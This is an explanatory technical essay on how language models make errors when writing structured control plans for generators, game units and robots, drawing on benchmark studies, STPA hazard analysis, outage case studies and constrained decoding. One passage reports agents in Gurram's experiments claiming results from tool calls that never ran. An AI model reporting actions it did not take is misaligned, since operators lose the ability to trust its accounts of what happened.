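A control plan mostly copies identifiers that are already in the prompt, which ought to be easier than interpreting emails. Two studies of a commercial travel agent, an AI system that searches for flights, suggest that models can still copy incorrectly. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang gave the agent lists of flights from real searches and asked it only to present them. The test used 50 queries in four conditions. In three, the model wrote the list itself, as a formatted table, as JSON, or as JSON under the provider's schema setting. Between 11% and 13% of the cells were wrong, with little difference between the formats. In the fourth, software sent the records straight to the user's screen, so the model could not alter them.

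The errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. A traveller can usually understand an abbreviated name, but in a command to a power grid, "Gen 2" instead of "G2" is an invented identifier.

A follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), measured how accuracy changes with the length of the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of a table of flights and asked to return only the afternoon departures. In the comparison condition, the model wrote only the filter, and ordinary code selected the rows. An answer counted as correct if it had the right number of rows and every field in the matching rows was right. Each figure comes from 18 runs, three on each of six routes.

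| Rows in the table | Correct when the model wrote out the rows | Correct when code selected them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

This scoring rule had the same weakness as the count check on the generator plan. A later audit found that the rule could give a perfect score to an answer with the right number of rows but not the right ones. A stricter rule lowered the model's scores slightly and left scores in the comparison condition essentially unchanged.

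Hoang also reviewed 99 failed answers from a related test. In 96 of them, the rows the model returned were real and almost entirely accurate, but the set of rows was wrong. In one conversation, the model should have shown 74 flights but showed 55. The user then asked for the afternoon departures, and the model returned 45 when there were only 11.

Stronger models handled longer tables. On one route, accuracy collapsed before the table reached 10 rows for GPT-4o mini, between 10 and 25 rows for Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 50 and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right in three of six runs with all 198 rows. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-4o mini broke the JSON partway through, or wrote "21h 55m" where the schema required a whole number. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the entire table in 35 runs, and in 29 of those its written summary still gave the correct number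 of flights. The number of commands reported in a summary is therefore poor evidence that the plan contains that many.

These figures probably overstate the risk for a plan that covers every unit, since the travel agent had to choose rows as well as copy them. Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the tests cover only flights. The trend with table size is still hard to dismiss, because the small tables were the first rows of the large ones.

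### Where invented identifiers come from

A model has more chances to make a mistake when it copies a long number. Many tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, split numbers into groups of up to three digits. The identifier 4299948033 from the COA-GPT prompt would take four tokens, and 16 such identifiers would take 64. Suppose, for illustration, that the model copies each token correctly with a probability of 99.99%, independently of the others. About one plan in 157 would then contain a wrong identifier, and a controller that plans every five minutes would produce nearly two such plans a day on average. The real probability surely varies with the model and the prompt.

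Hoang found corrupted identifiers in 25 of 943 answers for which the model had real data. In one, the model changed flight BR62 to BR68. In others it dropped or recombined the legs of connecting journeys, and one answer contained 24 such errors in 103 rows. Most of these cases came from runs with large tables. They look like copying errors, although the study contains no evidence linking them to how the model splits numbers into tokens.

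The effect of a copying error depends on what share of the possible numbers is assigned to units. Changing one digit of a ten-digit number can produce about 90 other numbers, and if there are only 16 units, hardly any of those numbers will belong to one. The error therefore usually produces an invented identifier, which a check against the registry will catch. If 100 units have the numbers 00 to 99, every such error produces the identifier of another real unit. Short identifiers are probably easier to copy, but errors in them are harder to catch.

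G7 in the example plan more likely comes from completing a pattern. Text that counts from G1 to G6 often goes on to G7, so a model trained to continue text will give G7 some probability even when the registry stops at G6. Similarly, if G4 is offline and the registry lists G1, G2, G3, G5 and G6, the model may write G4 after G3. This explanation is plausible but conjectural. The registry in the prompt makes such errors less likely, and a capable model should usually follow it.

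In a small pilot by Hoang, earlier turns in the conversation strongly influenced whether a model used its filter tool. In all five runs where the conversation already contained a finished answer with a table of flights, the model wrote its next answer in the same form without using the tool, despite an explicit instruction against it. The model used the tool in all five runs where the conversation instead showed an earlier tool call. Hoang doesn't treat this as a controlled experiment, since it covered one route and one model.

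Missing data is the best-documented cause of invented identifiers. The travel agent's search sometimes failed to run, so the prompt contained no flights. In one such case, the user asked for flights from London to Rome costing fewer than 10,800 points. The real data had 27, but the model returned two that did not exist, BA234 and VS123, with believable prices. It then filtered and sorted these invented flights for the rest of the conversation. In other cases it produced obvious placeholders such as UA123. When a table did reach the prompt, Hoang never saw the model replace it with an invented one.

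The prompt was part of the problem because its examples had taught the model to answer without searching. After repairs to the prompt and the search, inventions became rare but continued when the data still failed to arrive. A planner could fail in the same way if its registry query returned an empty list. The model might then write a well-formed plan for generators G1 to G6 on a grid whose generators have other names. Software can easily prevent this case by refusing to request a plan when the registry is empty.

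A model can also copy its own earlier mistakes. After a wrong answer, the travel agent's next answer was wrong 71.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% after a correct one. Some of this gap exists because conversations with large tables are hard throughout, and Hoang could trace at most 30% of the failures to an earlier faulty answer. A planner that has its old plans in the prompt could likewise keep using an identifier after the registry has dropped it.

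Models don't reliably notice when a tool call has run with a wrong argument. In Gurram's main experiment, software intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that fit the schema, such as Manchester for London or one patient's number for another's. The agent then saw the result of the altered call and could have corrected it. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points.

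Agents also reported results from tools they had never run, in 0% to 42.5% of Gurram's runs depending on the model. Much of this happened because the test software let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then ended the run without executing the call. The equivalent in a control system would be a message that G4 is now at 90 MW when no command reached it.

### HIVE: thousands of units

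HIVE is one of the few systems in which researchers have measured faulty plans for large numbers of units. *Harnessing Language for Coordination* reports tests of HIVE from around the end of 2024, which show how the faults arise but are a poor guide to current error rates.

Each step of a HIVE plan divides units into groups. A group has a list of unit numbers, a target position and a behaviour, such as attacking at close range. The model can list hundreds of units in a few characters by writing, for example, `[0:350]` for units 0 to 349. The software rejects a plan that breaks the format's grammar or uses an unknown unit number or behaviour, and a step is invalid if a unit belongs to more than one of its groups. A plan that leaves out a unit is still valid, because the unit keeps its previous orders or stands still. The rate of valid plans therefore doesn't measure omissions.

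The prompt lists mistakes to avoid. The model must write "archer", not "archers", use whole numbers for coordinates, enclose unit lists in square brackets, and keep comments out of the plan because they interfere with the parser. The list seems to record faults that turned up during development.

The prompt's example of a valid plan appears to break two of the prompt's rules. In step 1, as printed, the first group is `[0,1,2,10:]` and the second is `[10:15,30:]`, where `10:` means every unit from number 10 upwards. The prompt allows each unit only one group per step, but units 10 to 14 and all units from 30 upwards are in both groups. The prompt also asks for every unit to have a behaviour at every step, but units 3 to 9 are in neither group. A model that imitated the example closely would write an invalid plan. COA-GPT's template had similar faults, so it seems worthwhile to check the examples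 in a prompt with the same software that checks the plans.

The main experiment had five tasks, such as stopping an attack with 1,000 units or guarding a set of bridges. The researchers wrote ten slightly different prompts for each task, which made 50 prompts, and gave them to nine models:

- *OpenAI:* GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini.
- *Anthropic:* Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- *Google:* Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.
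- *Meta:* Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

Each model had one attempt per prompt. HIVE never returned a faulty plan for correction.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one invalid plan in 50. Llama 3 8B couldn't follow the format, and most of its plans were invalid. Even valid plans often lost the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 19 of its 50 games, Gemini 2.0 Flash won 18, GPT-4o won 12 and Llama 3 8B won none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true rate of invalid plans could plausibly be 10%, even if the 50 prompts were independent. They were not very independent, because they consisted of ten near-copies of each of five prompts.

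A second experiment varied the size of the battle from 200 to 4,000 units, using the first task and two models. GPT-4o returned more invalid and empty plans as the number of units grew, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such trend. The researchers' hardware limited the battles to 4,000 units, so the test doesn't show where Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have begun to fail.

GPT-4o may have failed because the prompt grew with every unit. HIVE supplied the health and coordinates of all units on both sides, so at three numbers per unit, 4,000 units add 12,000 numbers. The list of units in the plan is probably not the cause, since `[0:2000]` is hardly longer than `[0:100]`. The researchers don't test whether prompt length caused the failure, but if it did, compact notation for groups is only a partial solution, because it shortens the plan but not the prompt.

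Randomness in token choice also mattered. The main tests ran every model except o1-mini at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks the most probable token. In a separate test on one of the harder tasks, GPT-4o returned no plan in two of ten attempts at temperatures above 0.3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned an invalid plan in one of ten above 0.6.

### StarCraft and Diplomacy

In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models play full games of StarCraft II. One part of their system writes an order in words, such as "Build a Barracks", and a second part turns it into a JSON command with unit numbers and coordinates. Further checks send faulty orders back for correction. The researchers report the share of decisions that were valid and executable over 60 games against each of two levels of computer opponent.

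| Model | Valid, weaker opponent | Valid, stronger opponent | Games won, weaker opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5% | 88.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after extra training | 85.5% | 84.6% | 71.7% |

The extra training used examples from games that the system had won, including orders that the checks had rejected and their corrected versions. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of valid decisions from about 48% to about 85%, close to that of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Much of the small model's trouble evidently came from unfamiliarity with the game and its commands, which a designer can fix.

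"Invalid" probably covers more here than malformed commands and invented identifiers, since the system also checks whether the player has the resources for an action. Qwen2.5-7B won more than half its games against the weaker opponent, although fewer than half its decisions were valid. A StarCraft player can try again a moment later, so winning is weak evidence that the same model could safely run equipment that doesn't allow a second attempt.

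Diplomacy is closer to a structured plan, because each player writes orders for all their units and all players' orders take effect together. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each type of order succeeded. In games with four model players and no negotiation, the success rate for simple moves ranged from 47% for GPT-4 Turbo to 82% for o1-preview. Orders to support another player's unit succeeded at most 25% of the time. A legal move fails when another player blocks it, so these rates don't measure how often the models wrote invalid orders.

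The same paper includes a test that is more useful here, with 1,280 planning puzzles from standard collections and new variants. A model had to write a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, and software checked whether each action was possible. The table shows the share of all puzzles in which the plan broke a rule, for instance by using an action whose conditions were not met, and the share that failed for other reasons, such as unreadable output.

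| Model | Broke a rule | Unreadable or other fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 18.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.3% | 1.9% |
| o1-mini | 68.9% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 6.1% |

For every model, plans that parsed but contained impossible actions were far more common than plans that did not parse. GPT-4o's output parsed about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-4o broke the rules almost three times as often, so a designer who measured only parsing would have rated the two models equal. Reasoning helped unevenly, since the reasoning model o1 broke the fewest rules but the smaller o1-mini did much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

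### Which rates have probably fallen

None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest of late 2026, so current error rates can only be inferred. Broken syntax has probably become very rare in short plans. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, GPT-5.4's output already fit the schema almost every time on text passages. On the long meeting transcripts, it fit only 86.9% of the time, but the benchmark's limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut some answers short.

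HIVE would almost certainly get better results with current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released just before the paper, won 26 of the 50 games in a preliminary run, compared with 19 for its predecessor, though HIVE doesn't report its invalid plans separately. Copying errors in long tables have probably fallen too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got much further than the smaller models and newer models did much better in Arize's keyword test. How long a table the best current models can copy without error is still unknown, but a designer can test this for a particular registry by running a few thousand plans.

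I would expect less progress on wrong values that look reasonable, at least without reasoning.

GPT-4.1 got 78.3% of values right across all three kinds of source, and GPT-5.4, several versions later, got 79.8%. Both ran with reasoning off, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

Errors from outdated identifiers depend least on the model. If unit G4 goes offline after software has built the prompt, a model that copies every identifier correctly from the prompt will still send G4 a command.

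## What a missing or wrong command does to the controlled process

The effect of omitting a unit from a plan depends on the *default rule*, which determines what the receiving system does with a unit that gets no valid command. The same omission can therefore be a nuisance on one power grid and an emergency on another. Engineers may have set this rule long before anyone connected a language model to the equipment, so the planner's designers can't assume that it suits them.

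### Default rules

Five rules cover most of the possibilities:

- *Keep the last command.* A generator set to 80 MW goes on producing 80 MW.
- *Do nothing.* A robot halfway across a warehouse stands where it is.
- *Switch off.* The generator drops to zero.
- *Move to a safe state.* A drone lands, or a valve closes.
- *Substitute another action.* The receiving system picks a command of its own.

Keeping the last command and doing nothing may have the same effect on a generator that holds a setpoint, but they have different effects on anything that moves. If a robot's last command was to drive north at one metre per second, it will continue driving if it keeps that command and stop in the aisle if it does nothing.

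A state that is safe in the circumstances its designers had in mind can be unsafe in others. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the coast of Washington state, where people depend on car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Disabling one car in a car park would have been a minor matter, but the ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled all the rental cars at once. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

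Reaching a safe state can also require power. In another of their examples, from 2013, an aircraft's ventilation system should have drawn smoke from a failing battery out through cooling ducts. The system had to move valves first, but the unit that powered it had shut down because of the same battery fault.

Substitution is probably the hardest rule for the sender to anticipate. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. The pilot's command was valid, but an antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

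### Ten megawatts or ninety

In the faulty plan for the six-generator grid, G4 has no entry and the command for G7 reaches nobody. The other five generators rise from 80 MW to 90 MW, which gives 450 MW against a demand of 540 MW. The rest depends on G4. Ignoring losses in the lines, the possible outcomes are:

| Treatment of the plan | Units without a new command | Total output | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
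| Carry out the five valid commands | G4 holds at 80 MW | 530 MW | 10 MW |
| Carry out the five valid commands | G4 moves to a preset 40 MW | 490 MW | 50 MW |
| Carry out the five valid commands | G4 drops to zero | 450 MW | 90 MW |
| Reject the whole plan | All six hold at 80 MW | 480 MW | 60 MW |
| Reject the whole plan | All six switch off | 0 MW | 540 MW |

Rejecting a faulty plan can be worse than carrying it out. If units without commands hold their output, rejection makes the shortfall six times larger. Rejection is better if carrying out the plan would drop G4 to zero but rejecting it would leave all six generators running.

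The size of the grid matters too. Suppose N generators must each rise from a to b megawatts and the plan omits k of them. The shortfalls are then:

- k(b − a) if the omitted units hold
- kb if the omitted units drop to zero
- N(b − a) if the operator rejects the plan and every unit holds

Carrying out a plan that omits k of N generators leaves a larger shortfall than rejecting it whenever k/N exceeds (b − a)/b, where a is each generator's current output and b is its intended output. For a rise from 80 to 90 MW, this threshold is one in nine. One missing generator in six is above the threshold, so rejecting the plan is better. With one missing in twelve, carrying out the plan leaves a shortfall of 90 MW and rejecting it leaves 120 MW, so carrying it out is better under the same default rules.

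On a real grid, automatic controls on the other generators would respond to a shortfall within seconds. These figures therefore measure how much a faulty plan leaves for those controls to correct, not how many customers lose power.

Holding a missing unit at its current output can also be worse than rejecting the plan. Suppose demand stays at 480 MW and the plan is meant to shift 30 MW of production from G4 to G1 to relieve an overloaded line near G4. If the plan omits G4 and G4 holds its output, G1 still rises to 110 MW and the grid has 30 MW too much. Rejecting the plan would also have left the line overloaded, but it would have kept supply and demand in balance.

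A hold also gets worse with time. If demand rises by another 60 MW in each of the next two plans, G4's correct setpoint is 100 MW and then 110 MW. If the model keeps omitting G4, the unit is 10 MW short after the first plan, 20 MW after the second and 30 MW after the third, unless the planner receives G4's measured output and raises the other units' setpoints to compensate.

Software that blocks a pilot's command has contributed to aircraft accidents. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks the command to deploy them until signs such as weight on the wheels indicate a landing. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels slid over the water and those signs didn't appear. The reversers stayed off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown in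 a crosswind also kept a Tupolev's reversers from deploying. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This made the blocked command more harmful, because the engines pushed the aircraft forward and it hit a highway embankment.

### Unassigned units in HIVE

In HIVE, the strategy-game system, a unit without a new assignment keeps its previous one, and a unit that has never had an assignment does nothing, according to *Harnessing Language for Coordination*. An assignment consists of a target position and a *behaviour tree*, a small set of fixed rules that picks the unit's next action based on what the unit can see. If the model drops a unit halfway through a plan, the unit therefore keeps marching to its old target and fighting as before. A unit that the model never mentions stands still and, since it has no behaviour tree, presumably doesn't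 shoot back when attacked.

The software rejects unknown unit numbers and double assignments, but a plan that ignores 300 of a player's 500 archers passes without a message.

Accepting such plans is reasonable for a game, because a player may want one step of a HIVE plan to move only the archers while everyone else carries on. But a unit may also be missing from a step because the model omitted it by mistake, and software can't distinguish the two cases from the plan alone. For example, suppose step 1 sends two groups to opposite ends of a bridge, and step 2 should order both to attack. If step 2 mentions only the first group, the second waits at its end while the first attacks alone, which a commander might also have intended.

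An explicit command such as `hold(G4)` would separate the two meanings, because a unit without any entry would then always be a mistake.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, ideally before anyone builds them. Its premise is that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, as with the missile and the ferries. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands to processes and receive feedback from them. For each command, the analyst then looks for situations in which it could lead to a hazard. There are four types of *unsafe control action*, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

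1. *The controller doesn't give the command.* The brakes stay off as the aircraft rolls along the runway after landing.
2. *The controller gives the command when it is unsafe.* The brakes come on during a normal take-off. This type includes commands of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly.
3. *The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.* Braking starts too long after touchdown.
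4. *The command stops too soon or lasts too long.* The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas state that the list is provably complete. The fourth type applies only to commands with a duration. If the brakes have separate start and stop commands, the same problem falls under the third type, as a stop command that comes too early.

Each entry in the analysis must state the situation that makes the command unsafe, because engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe. For the generator plan, an entry could read, "The planner does not give G4 a setpoint while demand is rising." The analyst links this to a hazard (here, supply falling short of demand) and looks for causes in a separate step. The analyst also assumes the worst case, and so keeps the entry even if there is a backup elsewhere in the system.

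Keeping causes separate is useful here, because faults that look quite different in the text of a plan can reach the process as the same unsafe action:

| Fault in the plan | What the process receives | STPA type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | Nothing new for G4 | Not given |
| Malformed command, discarded | Nothing new for that unit | Not given |
| Malformed command, badly repaired by a parser | A setpoint nobody intended | Wrongly given |
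| Invented identifier | Nothing for the unit that should have had the command | Not given |
| Outdated identifier | A command for a unit that should stay disconnected | Wrongly given |
| Real command for the wrong unit | A wrong setpoint for G3 and none for G2 | Wrongly given and not given |
| Contradictory commands for one unit | Whichever arrives last | Wrong order or wrong size |
| Correct plan that arrives late | Setpoints for an earlier situation | Wrong timing |

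The classification in the first row depends on the default rule. If the rule is to hold, G4's old command of 80 MW stays in force after it should have ended, so the omission also belongs to the fourth type. Every setpoint lasts until another replaces it, because the command `set_output(unit, mw)` has no end time. An analyst who looked only for missing commands might overlook the old one that is still in force.

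Timing faults don't show up in the text of a plan. HIVE reports that models took 4 to 12 seconds to write a plan, while carrying it out took only 10 to 20 seconds on average, so it allowed one plan per game. A grid that gets a new plan every five minutes allows more time, but a reasoning model can use up much of it.

### Why an omission raises no alarm

Alarms respond to events, and a missing command doesn't produce one. G4's controller normally receives nothing between plans, so a missing command looks the same as the usual gap.

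A timer could help if every plan must contain a command for every unit, because G4's controller can then raise an alarm when more than five minutes pass without a command. Under a rule like HIVE's, where an absent entry may mean "carry on", the same timer would give constant false alarms, and operators would soon ignore it.

The planner's records look just as normal. If the software logs each generator's confirmation, it shows success for G1, G2, G3, G5 and G6. The only sign of the fault is an error for G7, which would not appear if the model had written G3 twice instead.

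Operators can eventually see that the grid is 10 MW short, but they can't tell from the total which generator is responsible, and a small error in the demand forecast would produce the same reading. Larger shortfalls are easier to notice but leave less time to respond.

### Units that share a limit

The units in a plan often depend on each other, even though their commands are listed separately. They may share a total, a corridor, a pipe or a stretch of airspace, and each command is then right only if the other units carry out theirs. Suppose two warehouse robots need to swap bays, but the plan leaves out the second robot's command. The first robot drives into a bay that is still occupied. Its command was valid and would have been safe if the second robot had moved too.

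Leveson and Thomas list braking more on one side than the other, which turns the aircraft, among the unsafe actions for aircraft brakes. If each wheel's brake counts as a unit, omitting the brakes on one side changes the aircraft's direction as well as reducing the total braking force.

The six generators share a demand of 540 MW. If omitting G4 from the plan drops its output to zero and automatic controls divide the missing 90 MW among the other five, each must produce 108 MW. They can do this if each has a limit of 120 MW. If the limit is 100 MW, they produce 500 MW together, which is 40 MW too little, and none has any reserve left. If one of the five then fails, the remaining four fall 140 MW short.

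Leveson and Thomas criticise older hazard analysis methods for assuming that components behave the same way alone as they do together. Software that checks a plan one command at a time relies on the same assumption.

### One name for two places

Official and company reports describe three failures that such faults caused in conventional software, in air traffic control, cloud computing and share trading. Because none involved a language model, they can't show how often a model's plan would cause a physical accident, or whether one already has, but they do show how far the effects of a single bad entry can spread.

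On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of all flight plans for UK air traffic control. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and a European system had added waypoints to the route, as it normally does. The UK software then had to find the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, and it accepted only points that also appeared in the airline's original plan.

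The first two candidates did not appear in the original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the flight left UK airspace long before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers. A backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

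Most of the checks described so far would have passed this plan. An investigation by NATS, the company that runs the system, found that the message was in a valid format. DVL was also a real waypoint. Checking a plan against a registry works only if each identifier refers to exactly one thing, but more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share their abbreviations with others. NATS had anticipated duplicates and covered them in its design document, but the manufacturer's programmers missed the relevant logic. The software processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination came up.

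Because of the default rule, one bad plan caused a national problem. The software could process about 800 plans an hour in a busy period, while staff could enter only about 60 by hand. The message system kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue because it removed a plan only after the software had processed it successfully. Whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the message system resent the plan and the software stopped again. It took the engineers more than four hours, with the manufacturer's help, to stop this from recurring.

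NATS also had a form of hold. Its system stores flight data four hours ahead, so controllers could keep working. But the stored data began to lose accuracy as soon as the updates stopped, because aircraft change their routes, speeds and departure times. NATS told the panel that it would have to restrict flights after about two hours, no matter how much data it had stored. On the day, it limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, then 60, then 30. No safety incidents resulted, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

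The panel and NATS disagreed about whether the software should have stopped. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and that controllers need data on every aircraft. The panel concluded that the design should have allowed for setting the faulty plan aside. The eventual fix, which moved that one message to a separate queue, supports the panel's view. But NATS's concern applies to any control system, because setting an entry aside creates an omission, and somebody then has to deal with the aircraft that entry described.

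### An empty record

The second failure involved DynamoDB, a large cloud database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Other programs find the database through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program called the Planner, which regularly writes a plan that assigns traffic for each of the database's DNS names to a set of machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect.

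On 19 October 2025, this arrangement failed in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor finally reached the database's main regional name and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
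4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because of its age, which removed every address for that name.

The result was an empty record and an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. In STPA's terms, a command given in the wrong order led to a command not being given. A language model's plan could fail in the same way if software checked it against the registry when the model wrote it but released it some minutes later.

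The effects spread to everything that shared the database. Holding the last state worked well for virtual servers that were already running, and they stayed healthy. But the system that manages the physical machines needed the database to check in with each machine every few minutes. As those checks failed, more and more machines became unavailable for new virtual servers. When the database came back, the system had so many machines to re-register that its attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers needed about three more hours to clear the backlog.

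Later that morning, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks failed, and the software took healthy machines out of service, which reduced the capacity for everyone else. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal. Removing a machine that seems faulty is a switch-off rule, and it works as long as only a few machines seem faulty at once. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, can remove when health checks fail. The database was unreachable for less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted more than fourteen hours.

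### One server in eight

The third case is the clearest example of an omitted unit. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, and nobody reviewed the work.

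The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg. On 1 August, orders with this marker started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

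The missed server had kept its last state, which had been harmless for years but became dangerous because the marker's meaning had changed in the rest of the system. The same could happen to a generator or robot that misses a change of operating mode and then receives a command that means something different in the new mode.

In this case, one of Knight's systems warned staff before the market opened, sending them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

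Knight's attempt to repair the fault made it worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which returned all eight to the same earlier version. This is often a sensible way to undo a bad update, but orders with the marker kept arriving, and now all eight servers responded to them with Power Peg.

The installation missed one of eight servers, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the error.

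## Constraining the plan while the model writes it

Software can block some mistakes while a language model is writing a plan, instead of finding them afterwards. In *constrained decoding*, software checks the possible next tokens against a schema at every step and rules out those that would break it. Which mistakes this prevents depends on the schema. One natural schema for the six generators makes it impossible for a finished plan to leave out G4, while another allows the omission.

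### Masking the next token

Before the model starts writing, a program called an engine translates the schema into something it can follow one token at a time. Some engines build a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Others use a grammar, whose rules can also describe brackets nested to any depth. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that follows:

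1. The engine updates its state with the text written so far.
2. It works out which tokens could come next in a valid plan and gives each of them a 1 and all others a 0. This list is the *mask*.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities.
4. Software multiplies each probability by the mask, so forbidden tokens get zero.
5. Software picks one of the remaining tokens, and the cycle repeats until it picks the stop token.

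The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so software divides each by their sum. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and m(v) is 1 or 0, the new probability is

q(v) = m(v) p(v) / Σᵤ m(u) p(u)

Suppose the schema allows only the names G1 to G6. The model has already written entries for G1, G2, G3, G5 and G6, and has begun the sixth with `{"unit": "G`. With made-up probabilities, the next step could look like this:

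| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `7` | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| `4` | 30% | 1 | 60% |
| `3` | 15% | 1 | 30% |
| `6` | 5% | 1 | 10% |

If software picks `4`, the only valid continuation is the closing quotation mark, the comma and the name "mw". The model next has more than one valid option at the number.

The mask makes G7 impossible and doubles the chance of the correct name, but it also doubles the chance of a second entry for G3 or G6, from 20% to 40%. This can do more harm than good, because a simple check of names would catch G7 but not a second G3.

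Constraints can make generation faster, because the engine enforcing them can write text without running the model wherever only one continuation is valid. Geng and colleagues timed several engines on schemas for function calls, using Llama 3.1 8B. Guidance, an engine that does this, took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the model without constraints. Two others, llama.cpp and Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds, and Outlines also spent 3.5 seconds preparing each schema.

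### Two schemas for six generators

The most obvious schema describes a list:

```json
{"type": "array", "minItems": 6, "maxItems": 6,
 "items": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "unit": {"enum": ["G1", "G2", "G3", "G4", "G5", "G6"]},
     "mw": {"type": "number"}},
   "required": ["unit", "mw"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

The schema lets each of the six entries have any of the six generator names, so it allows 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences of names. Only 720 of them (1.5%) include every generator. A plan that lists G3 twice and omits G4, for example, still satisfies every rule in the schema.

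The alternative is a form with one field per generator:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "G1": {"type": "number"}, "G2": {"type": "number"},
   "G3": {"type": "number"}, "G4": {"type": "number"},
   "G5": {"type": "number"}, "G6": {"type": "number"}},
 "required": ["G1", "G2", "G3", "G4", "G5", "G6"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Now the mask blocks the closing bracket until all six names have appeared, and `additionalProperties` blocks a seventh. According to the developer guides *Structured Outputs* (OpenAI) and *Structured outputs* (Anthropic), both companies' models write required fields in the schema's order. The model therefore chooses only the six numbers, and it can't stop early, add G7 or list G3 twice.

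This guarantee covers only plans that the model finishes. Both companies warn that the output may break the schema if the model reaches its token limit or refuses the request. With Anthropic, a refusal arrives with the status code for a successful request, and only a separate field shows why the model stopped. A controller should check that field before it reads the plan. It should also run an ordinary validator on the plan. The validator will reject a truncated plan because required names are missing, even if a lenient parser has repaired the brackets.

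The `uniqueItems` keyword doesn't guarantee that the list includes all six names when the entries also contain setpoints, because G3 can still appear twice with different setpoints. It would work if the entries were only names, since six different names out of six must include all of them.

Even for bare names, an automaton that enforces the rule during generation needs a separate state for each set of names the model may already have used, and n names can form 2ⁿ sets. Six generators give 64 sets, 16 give 65,536, and 1,000 give more than 10³⁰⁰. Custom code could instead keep a list of used names and mask them, but standard schemas don't offer this.

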